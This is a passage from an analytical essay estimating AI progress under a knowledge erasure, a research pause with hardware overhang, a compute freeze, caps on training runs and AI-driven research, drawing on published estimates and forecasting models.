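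If researchers worked at the same speed as before, ten years of lost progress would take ten years to repeat, whatever the constant yearly rate of improvement. If methods improve faster than we think, an erasure would destroy more, but researchers would also regain it faster. The rate matters much more if people try to replace the lost methods with computing power.

### Could more chips replace the lost methods?

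Suppose that researchers lost everything since the LSTM, never rediscovered any of it and relied on bigger computers. At 4.1-fold growth a year, the time needed to make up a loss of F is

years = log(F) / log(4.1)

This gives 5.8 years for a loss of 3,360 and 7.1 years for 22,000.

Those figures are for matching the models of 2023. Matching later ones would take longer, because old methods fall further behind as models grow. If the gain rises as C^0.33 and the compute behind modern models also grows 4.1-fold a year, the LSTM falls behind by another four months every year. To match a modern model trained with 10^27 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 135,000 times as much compute, or 8.4 years of growth. These estimates extrapolate Gundlach's curves even further beyond the experiments, so only the direction of the trend is reliable.

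Money also can't buy everything the methods provided. Adding chips shortens an LSTM's training much less than a transformer's, because an LSTM must read a text in order. Pretraining alone also doesn't teach a model to reason at length or follow instructions well. A strict erasure would also remove the LSTM and every other neural network. However, researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so the true gap between the two may be smaller.

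Inefficient training methods would make a frontier model unaffordable, but they would hardly hinder early experiments, because people could still afford to train small models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent program called nanochat, which produces an equally good model for $73. The paper's author, who has never trained a language model, guesses that the 600-fold saving comes from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), software tuned to the chips (2.5) and better data (8). Since the chips survive, a team that knew only the methods of 2019 would keep the hardware saving and pay roughly $7,300 today.

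### What did the ideas cost to find?

The alternative is to rediscover the methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing power it took to discover them the first time. (He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments.

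Peter Barnett studied how much computing power 36 machine-learning innovations needed, mainly to find out whether limiting it would slow research. His figures are just as useful for estimating how long recovery from an erasure would take. About half the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU from 2022. Nine used a negligible number of operations, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check the speed.

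The transformer is the best example. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced it, trained all its models on one machine with eight GPUs, using about 4 × 10^19 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so eight of them running at 40% of full speed could repeat every experiment in the paper in about three and a half hours.

These figures understate how much compute the research took. Peter Barnett didn't count failed experiments, which papers rarely describe. He also left out later checks that a method still works in large models, the earlier research behind each paper, reasoning training and other post-training, and anything companies have kept secret. The compute needed is rising too. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year.

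Even if finding the transformer took a thousand times as much compute as "Attention Is All You Need" reports, researchers who still had the data centres could do the work in 28 hours with a thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed. The main limits on rediscovery would therefore be thinking of the right experiment and persuading someone to test it at scale, rather than computing power.

Rediscovering how to prepare data might be easier. Patel and Han relay a remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements came from filtering text in different ways and testing which version produced the best model. Researchers could run such tests again because the web would still be available.

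### An estimate in three stages

Recovery has three main stages. Somebody must decide that training large networks is worth a lot of money, researchers must find the methods, and engineers must relearn how to manage very large training runs.

| Stage | People remember that large models worked | Nobody remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to try | 0–0.5 years | 1–5 years |
| Finding the methods | 2–4 years | 3–6 years |
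| Relearning large-scale training | 1–2 years | 1–2 years |
| Total | 3–6.5 years | 5–13 years |

The table rests on these assumptions:

- Researchers need roughly the same kinds of ideas as before. The original path from AlexNet in 2012 to OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024 took 12 years.
- They cover it three to six times faster than the first time if they remember what large models could do, and two to four times faster if they don't.
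- Relearning large-scale training starts only after the methods are available. In practice the stages would overlap, which would shorten the total.
- Companies and governments keep the chips running and pay for about as much research as they did in the years after 2012.
- Statistics, calculus and control theory survive, including the standard ways of adjusting numbers to reduce an error.

How fast researchers would rediscover the field is a matter of judgement. They wouldn't have to wait for chips or data, as researchers after 2012 often did, and experiments that once took days would take hours. But faster chips don't make people think faster, and many steps depend on earlier ones. Every atomic bomb programme after the first took longer than the first, which is another reason not to assume a fast recovery. Researchers also took two years to correct Kaplan's mistaken scaling rules.

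Some gains would return sooner than others. If Gundlach and his co-authors are right, finding something like the transformer and training it on the right amount of text would restore most of the lost pretraining efficiency. Researchers might do that within the first few years, then spend several more on reasoning training, data and the many small fixes that keep a large training run from failing.

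The wait before anyone tries is the least reliable estimate in the table. The surviving chips would shorten it, because their owners would be eager to find a use for expensive machines built to multiply matrices. Statisticians already fit simple formulas to data by reducing an error, and someone would eventually try a much larger formula. However, backpropagation went largely unused in neural networks for 16 years, and slow computers were only part of the reason.

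A long wait would also undermine the assumption that the chips remain. Data-centre chips wear out within years, and their owners would not replace them without customers. If the owners found no use for the chips in the first five years, researchers might have to start with much less computing power than they had when the knowledge was erased, and recovery could take longer than 13 years.

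## If research stopped while chips kept improving, would AI catch up afterwards?

If chips kept improving during a research pause, researchers could run the old methods on much better hardware as soon as the pause ended. Some people therefore expect AI progress to make up most of the lost time, while others expect it to resume roughly where it stopped.

### The hardware overhang argument

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the argument in a 2023 essay against pausing AI. In outline:

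1. Governments stop companies from developing more capable AI but leave chip research alone, because consumer electronics and scientific computing also need chips.
2. Calculations keep getting cheaper. Belrose expected the performance that a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021. A fixed budget would then buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.
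3. Companies may not use this power to train better models, so a hardware overhang builds up.
4. When the pause ends, companies train much larger models at once and capabilities jump.

Belrose thought the jump would be smaller if governments ended the pause gradually, but she doubted that they would manage this well.

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI used the same idea to argue for building AGI soon. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum copy of his statement, argues that if AGI comes early there will be less spare computing power, so later progress will probably be more gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a critic of AI companies, calls this an excuse and points out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't affect whether a pause would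 create an overhang.

Belrose and Altman were mainly worried that a sudden jump would be dangerous, but the size of the jump also determines how long the delay is. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. In one, companies catch up to the level they would have reached without the pause, so there is no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes from its old level at its old rate, so a five-year pause causes a five-year delay. He thinks the actual outcome would be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

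### Three versions of a five-year pause

A rough calculation shows what has to continue during a pause for AI to catch up. Suppose that training compute normally grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, two of the estimates given earlier. Effective compute then grows 12.3-fold a year. If the effective compute available for a new model grows g-fold a year during a pause of P years, then

years regained = P × log(g) / log(12.3)

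delay = P − years regained

If all research stops and budgets stay level, the only gain comes from operations per dollar, which grow about 1.3-fold a year. After five years, the same money buys about 3.7 times as much computing power (1.3^5). Effective compute normally grows that much in about half a year, so a five-year pause causes a delay of about four and a half years.

| What stops for five years | What keeps growing | Growth over five years | Years regained | Delay in years |
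|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research; budgets stay level | Operations per dollar | 3.7-fold | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Large training runs; budgets stay level | Operations per dollar and methods | 900-fold | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Large training runs only | Operations per dollar, methods, budgets and chip stocks | 280,000-fold | 5 | Close to 0 |

In the last row, cheaper calculations account for half a year of the five years regained, better methods for 2.2 years, and growing budgets and chip stocks for 2.3. Better chips therefore contribute the least to the hardware overhang, even though it is named after them. Belrose's 16-fold gain over ten years equals about 1.1 years of normal progress, so if nothing else improved, a ten-year pause would still delay AGI by nearly nine years.

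The delay is close to zero only if companies keep buying more chips every year for training runs they cannot start during the pause. They might do so if they also needed the chips to serve customers or expected the pause to end soon.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also divides the overhang into investment, hardware and software, and adds a rate at which developers can use up each one. The table assumes that they use up all three on the day the pause ends. That assumption is least realistic in the last row, where the first new training run would need about 1,160 times as much compute as the largest earlier one. Stein-Perlman points out that a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the company had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier.

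If engineers made each training run ten times larger than the last, they would need about three runs to make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company does better by waiting for improved chips and methods. At six to nine months each, three runs would return AI to its old trend roughly two years after the pause, and AGI would arrive late if it needed a model from that period.

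Construction could slow the recovery further if budgets had stayed level, because companies would have to build larger data centres before returning to their old growth rate. Epoch AI says a large cluster usually takes one to two years to build, and a very large data centre one to three. xAI built its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, but Meta expects to spend four to five years on its Hyperion site.

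The table also assumes that AGI would otherwise have arrived after the pause ended. Suppose it would have arrived two years into a five-year pause. Even if companies caught up completely on the first day afterwards, AGI would be three years late, unless somebody had reached it with small training runs during the pause. A pause therefore causes the longest delays if AGI is close.

### What happens to money, staff and demand for chips?

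The main reply to the overhang argument is that a pause would also slow chip development and the other work that AI progress depends on. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay written in August 2023 and published later, lists what companies need to build more capable models: chips, algorithms, software for managing large training runs, and skilled people working together. A pause would reduce demand for all of these, so chip makers would spend less on research and new production, investors would put less money into AI, and fewer people would enter the field.

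The essay adds that many improvements have to happen in a fixed order, so extra chips would not let researchers skip the steps they had missed. But it says a sharp jump would be more likely if a pause held back only one of these inputs while the others advanced at full speed.

Stein-Perlman describes similar effects. AI tools speed up research, sales pay for more chips, users' conversations provide data, and impressive results attract staff. A pause would weaken all of these effects. If the loss of staff and investment halved the pace of progress for two years after the pause, the delay would grow by a year.

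Commenters raised several objections to *Against "argument from overhang risk"*. One pointed out that Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games, and that people would want chips to run existing models even if nobody could train new ones. Another thought that a pause would discourage many people from joining the field only if it lasted more than five years and everybody expected it to continue. Chip makers' research budgets would also take a few years to fall because of existing commitments.

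Several readers thought that a real pause would cover only the largest training runs. Other research would continue, and it would still be worth funding because current models already make money. One reader guessed that such a pause would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. A pause could also attract new competitors, who could catch up with the leaders' current knowledge while the leaders were unable to train larger models.

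One reader estimated the overhang after a three-year pause. He assumed that Nvidia would release three generations of chips, each four times better than the last, for a 64-fold gain. He thought better methods would add another factor of 64 and doubling budgets every year would add a factor of 8. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 32,000-fold.

That estimate is too high, because it implies that pausing would speed AI up. Without a pause, effective compute would grow 12.3-fold a year, or only about 1,900-fold in three years. With the rates used in the table and his doubling budgets, the gain over a three-year pause is 1.3^3 × 3^3 × 2^3, or about 475-fold. That equals two and a half years of normal progress, so the pause would delay AI by about six months. His argument still holds in this weaker form if budgets keep doubling.

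The essay's evidence on budgets is thin, because the GPU shortage of 2023 fits three explanations. The essay's author took it as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious still if their largest customers stopped buying. Readers replied that expanding a factory takes time, however confident its owners are, and that a company with little competition can raise profits by producing less.

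Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are considering different kinds of pause. The essay makes the more convincing case if all research stops, but the objections are stronger if only large training runs are limited.

### Did other technologies catch up after an interruption?

In late 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague of Stein-Perlman's, searched for overhangs in the history of other technologies. He looked at several hundred graphs, mostly from two collections. One has 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and the quantity produced. The other has 21 case studies of technical progress, most of which track the best performance achieved over time.

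Heninger looked for steady trends that stopped for a time and then rose quickly back to their old paths. For each one he found, he checked whether an outside event had caused the interruption and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

His nearest match was the land speed record for cars. The Second World War interrupted progress in 1939. Someone set a new record in 1947, but rapid progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers had been able to get them more easily since the late 1950s. Record speeds rose extremely fast for two years but never quite reached the pre-war trend, and then progress stopped again.

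Even this case is weak evidence about an industry as large as AI. The most expensive record cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and neither governments nor companies had much reason to hurry. Heninger thinks somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more.

Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, because their capacity grew, levelled off and then rose quickly back to its old trend. But the cause of the interruption was technical, since the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops work that could have continued.

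Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is closer to a government pause. During those years, factories became more efficient and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger found no reliable figures for the cost of alcohol before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after it than before, so a sudden large fall in price seems unlikely.

A reader suggested warships as a possible example of catching up after a pause. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited them until 1936, and the United States built an enormous fleet a few years later. Heninger found that the available figures for fleet size were too unreliable to use. The growth also came more from World War II than from any technology that had built up during the treaty.

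Heninger concludes that an overhang should not be the default expectation for AI, but the evidence is weaker than "several hundred graphs" suggests. An overhang can appear only if an outside event stops a technology while its main inputs keep improving, and few of the graphs show that. The search therefore found one partial example of an overhang among a handful of relevant cases. Stein-Perlman had already doubted that any good historical comparison exists.

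### Why catch-up growth may be rare

Heninger offers three explanations. The political one is that governments seldom end a temporary ban on schedule and return to the old rules. The people who won the ban are still there when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence.

Heninger's example is the pause on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt because of possible biological hazards. Heninger describes this as a ban on all such experiments, but the scientists who wrote the request asked to halt only certain kinds. The academy couldn't enforce the halt, but researchers complied. After a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, strict guidelines replaced the halt, and the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much American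 medical research, required its grant holders to follow them. The authorities later relaxed some of the rules, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

The field still grew quickly. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. The case supports Heninger's claim that restrictions outlast a pause, but also shows that lasting restrictions do not always deter researchers or investors. The halt lasted less than a year and covered only part of the field, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a five-year halt.

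His second explanation is that a ban ends the excitement that young industries depend on. Investors can return quickly afterwards, but people who have changed careers return more slowly, and students may have chosen other subjects.

A pause in AI research would also reduce demand for chips, so chips might improve more slowly. A break in record attempts by jet-powered racing cars made no difference to engine makers because the cars used so few engines, but AI companies are much more important to chip makers.

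People usually expect little catch-up after progress is interrupted, as the example of nuclear power shows. The cost of building American reactors was falling in the 1960s, then rose as safety rules became stricter. Supporters of nuclear power think lighter rules could cut costs tenfold, back to the 1960s level, but they do not expect the millionfold cut that would come from extending the 1960s trend to the present. Builders learn partly by building, so they missed what they would have learned from the reactors that were never built.

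### Is AI different because it depends on computing power?

A reader on the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, which a pause would stop. AI may instead be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

The difference is real, but its effect is smaller than the objection implies. In the table, cheaper calculations alone recovered only half a year out of five. Most of the growth in training compute has come from companies buying more chips and using them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027 because of the nine-month limit. The objection therefore holds only if companies also keep spending.

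AI's history may be a better comparison than racing cars. For a long time, few laboratories worked on deep networks. Then AlexNet combined methods from the 1980s with graphics cards from 2010, and rapid progress followed.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the boom since ChatGPT also used up an overhang. Before ChatGPT's 2022 release, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games. Factories could switch from other chips to AI chips, and a vast amount of digital text was available for training.

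These examples suggest that progress can speed up when people find a use for existing hardware, but that the speedup takes time. Ten years passed between AlexNet and ChatGPT, during which researchers invented the transformer and learned to train large models. Researchers returning from a pause would already have those methods, so they should need less time, but they would still have to solve whatever problems came next.

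### How much does chip-making now depend on AI?

A pause in AI research would have made little difference to Nvidia's plans when the company earned most of its money from games. But in the quarter to late July 2026, data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue, or more than 92%, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Games and everything else brought in about $7 billion. The case for calling Nvidia a games company was therefore much weaker by 2026 than in 2023.

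Part of the $89 billion would survive a pause, because data centres also buy chips to run finished models. Nvidia estimated in early 2024 that this use had brought in about 40% of its data-centre revenue over the previous year. If the share were still 40% and every other data-centre sale stopped, Nvidia's quarterly revenue would fall to about $43 billion. Its revenue had doubled in a year, so this would be roughly its mid-2025 level. Nvidia could still afford to design new chips, though it might have less reason to hurry.

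Other parts of the industry depend on AI too. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The resulting shortage has already raised the prices of laptops and phones. If AI companies bought less, makers of those products would probably buy some of the freed factory capacity, though at lower prices. The factories would stay fairly busy and could switch back to AI chips after the pause.

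During a pause on large training runs, companies would keep using their existing chips to serve customers. Second Thoughts reports that the price of renting four-year-old H100s has risen sharply because there are too few chips of any age to meet demand. When the pause ended, companies might have to take chips away from paying customers before they could train anything much bigger.

Chip manufacturers fund their factories mostly from sales. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, earned 51% of its 2024 revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and ordinary processors. Phones brought in another 35%. Governments also contribute, but usually much less. In 2024, the United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona factories that the company expected to cost more than $65 billion. Phone sales and subsidies would therefore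 keep some construction going without AI, though probably at a slower pace.

Most of the money spent on AI chips comes from a few companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. All four have large businesses besides AI and could keep buying chips during a pause, but their shareholders might object if nobody knew when the companies could train better models.

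Factories respond slowly to changes in demand. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. During a pause of a year or two, most of the factories already under construction would open anyway. A pause of five years or more would also affect factories that companies had not yet started building.

Slower chip improvement would add little to the delay if all research had stopped and budgets stayed flat. If operations per dollar grew by 15% a year instead of 30%, the delay from a five-year pause would rise only from about 4.5 years to 4.7. Slower purchasing would add much more in a pause limited to large training runs. If the computing power available for training doubled each year instead of growing 4.1-fold, while methods kept improving, the delay would rise from close to zero to about 1.4 years.

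## If computing power stopped growing, how much slower would progress be?

In a compute freeze, research continues but training runs soon stop getting larger, so C stops growing. A, the multiplier for better methods, is harder to predict. If researchers need ever larger experiments to find improvements, methods will improve more slowly too and the delay will be long. If small experiments are enough, methods will keep improving almost as fast as before. The two-and-a-half-year delay in the earlier example of a 1,000-fold threshold rests on this second assumption.

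### A formula for slower compute growth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out what would happen to the trend if compute grew more slowly. Their argument runs as follows:

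1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C.
2. Methods improve through experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A can therefore keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if experiment compute keeps growing too.
3. If the growth of experiment compute halves, the growth of A eventually halves as well.
4. Training and experiments take fairly constant shares of a company's research compute, so A and C slow down together.
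5. Time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates for years. This fits the first four steps only if a given percentage rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage.

The result is

growth rate of time horizon = k × growth rate of compute

where k is a constant estimated from past data. On their figures, ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. Ten times the total compute makes it nearly eight times longer, because researchers also use the extra compute to find better methods.

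Whitfill and his co-authors tested the fifth step by comparing models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute, so only C varies. On logarithmic scales, the horizon should then rise in a straight line with compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within groups of results, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The line flattened at the top, partly because the developers trained the largest Llama model on no more text than the smaller ones. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

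This test supports the link between effective compute and task length, but it doesn't show that better methods depend on experiment compute, which is the assumption that matters most in a freeze. The steady growth since 2019 doesn't show it either, because staff, money and experience grew over the same years.

Whitfill and his co-authors based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its own spending, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On this forecast, AI systems reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggests. They reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for harder tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress needed happens after compute growth slows.

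The flattening at the top of the line could also be real. Allowing for it raises the estimated delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

These delays come from slower growth, so a complete freeze would cause longer ones. Taken literally, the formula implies that progress would eventually stop. In a second version, methods also depend on the number of researchers, and halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That version is linear too, so if compute stopped growing, the horizon would still grow at roughly a tenth of its old rate as long as companies kept hiring researchers.

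### Why the date of the freeze matters

Eli Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model in 2026 to estimate the effect of a complete freeze. The first milestone in the table is an automated coder, an AI system that can take over a company's programming.

| Growth of compute stops | Automated coder arrives | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 |
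| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 |

In the model, freezing compute two years earlier delays the automated coder by about nine years rather than one year. Lifland explained this with a simplified version of the model. He assumed that ten times as much experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, whereas a hundred times as many people makes it two or three times as productive. He expects experiment compute to grow by a factor of 2 to 3 each year and staff by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Under these assumptions, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

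A freeze removes that 70% gradually, because researchers keep the chips they have and lose only those they would have received later. Methods improve at nearly their normal rate at first, then slow to about 30% of it. Training compute supplies about half of all progress in this account, and its contribution ends much sooner. Overall progress therefore starts at about half its normal speed and falls towards 15%.

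In the model, the automated coder is only about 1.2 years away at normal speed at the start of 2029. At half speed, reaching it takes about 2.4 years, close to the 2.2 years in the full model. At the start of 2027 it is more than three years away, so researchers have to work through the slow years as well, and their average speed is about a quarter of normal. A freeze in 2029 also leaves them with more hardware, because at two- to threefold growth a year, companies would have four to nine times as much experiment compute as in 2027.

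A freeze in computing power delays AGI most when AGI is far away, because the slowdown takes time to build up, whereas a research pause delays it most when AGI is close.

The delay also depends on the milestone. A freeze in 2029 delays the automated coder by one year and superintelligence by nearly four. The delay to AGI would presumably fall between the two.

Lifland's dates depend on one forecaster's settings in an unreleased version of the model, and the figures for research productivity come from interviews and surveys. Oliver Habryka guessed a fourfold slowdown before Lifland ran the model, but his guess is not independent support because he also assumed that about half of the progress in methods depends on growing hardware. Another participant in the same discussion expected progress to slow by a factor of only 1.3 to 3, because he thought companies already had enough chips for very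 powerful AI.

### Which inputs are out of date?

The forecast for month-long tasks dates from November 2025, and some of its inputs have changed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. If a month of work is about 167 hours, month-long tasks are only 3.4 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, that takes two years, so models would handle month-long tasks around spring 2028 if compute growth didn't slow, instead of 2029. More of the progress would then happen before any slowdown in compute growth, which would shorten the delay.

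Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected newer estimates of other inputs:

- **Staff.** Whitfill and his co-authors assumed that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. Newer data suggest two- to threefold growth at leading laboratories. In their version with researchers, this would leave progress at about 14–21% of its old speed after a freeze, not 10%.
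- **Methods.** Their 3.5-fold yearly rate has a wide confidence interval, about 2-fold to 37-fold, and Epoch AI's newer best guess is 10-fold. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips now does, C supplies about half of all progress on the older figure but only a third on the newer one. A freeze would then do less damage at first.
- **Running AI researchers.** Both versions of the formula leave out the compute that companies use to run AI systems as research assistants. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

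A company could also partly offset a freeze by moving chips from experiments to final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. OpenAI could therefore have made a final run up to ten times larger without buying more chips. A tenfold increase equals about 1.6 years of growth at 4.1-fold a year, but the company could do this only once and would have to give up its experiments.

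### Could researchers manage with small experiments?

About half of the 36 innovations in Peter Barnett's catalogue would have been possible even if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2 or at eight H100 chips. This is evidence against an assumption in both models, that methods improve much more slowly when experiments stop growing. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips will probably not slow it much in rival countries.

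A freeze is far looser than either limit, since a leading company would keep a hundred thousand chips or more. But experiments are using more computing power over time. Barnett projects that if past trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, enough for over a thousand such projects. If the computing power needed per project kept growing 2.5-fold a year and the company added no chips, a single project would need a full year of the company's computing power after nearly eight years.

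Barnett left out failed attempts and later checks. If including them makes the true cost 100 times higher, the same thing happens after less than three years. If it makes the cost 1,000 times higher, the company would already be limited to about one such project a year in 2028.

Past experiments may also have been larger than necessary. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more computing operations, which could mean either that good ideas required them or that researchers used whatever hardware they had. He expects researchers with limited computing power to run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner.

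Counting innovations also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the steady growth of compute, more than the supply of new ideas, may explain most measured progress in algorithms. If so, researchers could still make many discoveries if compute stopped growing, but they would be worth less because nobody could use them in larger models.

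The disagreement depends on how well people can substitute for the computing power used in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from price changes was inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, or at least ask research managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

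### How better methods erode a limit on training

A government that wants to prevent a dangerous system might cap the size of a single training run. Better methods weaken such a cap because they reduce the compute that the system needs. If the system needs G times the permitted compute today and methods improve r-fold a year, the cap stops working after

years = log(G) / log(r)

The table uses several of the rates that researchers have estimated. The lowest is for small models and comes from Gundlach and colleagues.

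| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until the cap fails, 10-fold gap | Years until the cap fails, 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 5.7 | 17.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Lowering the cap every year would keep it below what a dangerous system needs, but governments would soon have to monitor very small computers. If a dangerous system needs 10^24 operations today and algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, it would need about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which a single H100 chip could perform in four months.

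In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) therefore argues that a cap alone is not enough. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of more powerful AI. Under the plan he describes, governments would ban training runs above a threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, or that lets people train one model across many small sites. He thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions of this kind.

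"A few months" is a cautious figure. Three months of progress reduces the compute needed by about a quarter at 3-fold a year, and by nearly two-thirds at 60-fold a year. A cap would fail within a few months only if governments had set it just below the dangerous level. With a 1,000-fold margin, it would last for years, even at the fastest rate in the table. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so a government can't tell how large its margin is.

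The highest rate probably overstates the problem because it depends partly on copying stronger models. Under a cap, developers would have no stronger models to copy once they matched the best existing ones. The methods would also have to work in models small enough to stay under the cap, so the rate for small models may be the better guide.

Research restrictions are harder to enforce than limits on hardware. Barnett suggests that governments could track researchers and interview them regularly, which might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state could run a secret programme. Restrictions on people would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research.

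### What if AI systems do the research?

Companies already use AI systems for part of this work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. The index rates each piece of AI research from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

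The index measures who does the work, and agents could do a large share of it without making progress much faster. They might mostly take over easy tasks while people still limit the overall pace. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has found human code review is now a bottleneck.

To estimate the effect on progress, Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI would speed up its own development even if human staff, compute and other outside inputs stayed level. This is close to a compute freeze in which companies also stop hiring. Better methods produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps find better methods. In their model, progress accelerates if

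return to research × extra research effort per point × 6.5 > 1

A point means one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The number 6.5 comes from Epoch's data, in which each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

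The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point.

That estimate is probably too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

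The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If methods now improve 10-fold a year while research effort still grows threefold, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold and the 4% estimate below it. But research effort has probably also grown faster, given how quickly OpenAI expanded its use of coding assistants. That would raise the threshold again.

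We can use the same model to estimate how much AI research would help during a freeze. Let b be 1 minus the left side of the condition. If methods start out improving threefold a year and all other inputs stay level, then after t years they have improved by a factor of

(1 + 1.1 × b × t)^(1/b)

This assumes that, without help from AI, a fixed research effort makes the same absolute gain in efficiency every year, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking.

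| Extra research effort per point | Improvement in methods over five years | Equivalent years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5-fold | 1.7 |
| 4% | 9-fold | 2.0 |
| 9% | 16-fold | 2.5 |
| 15% | 243-fold | 5.0 |

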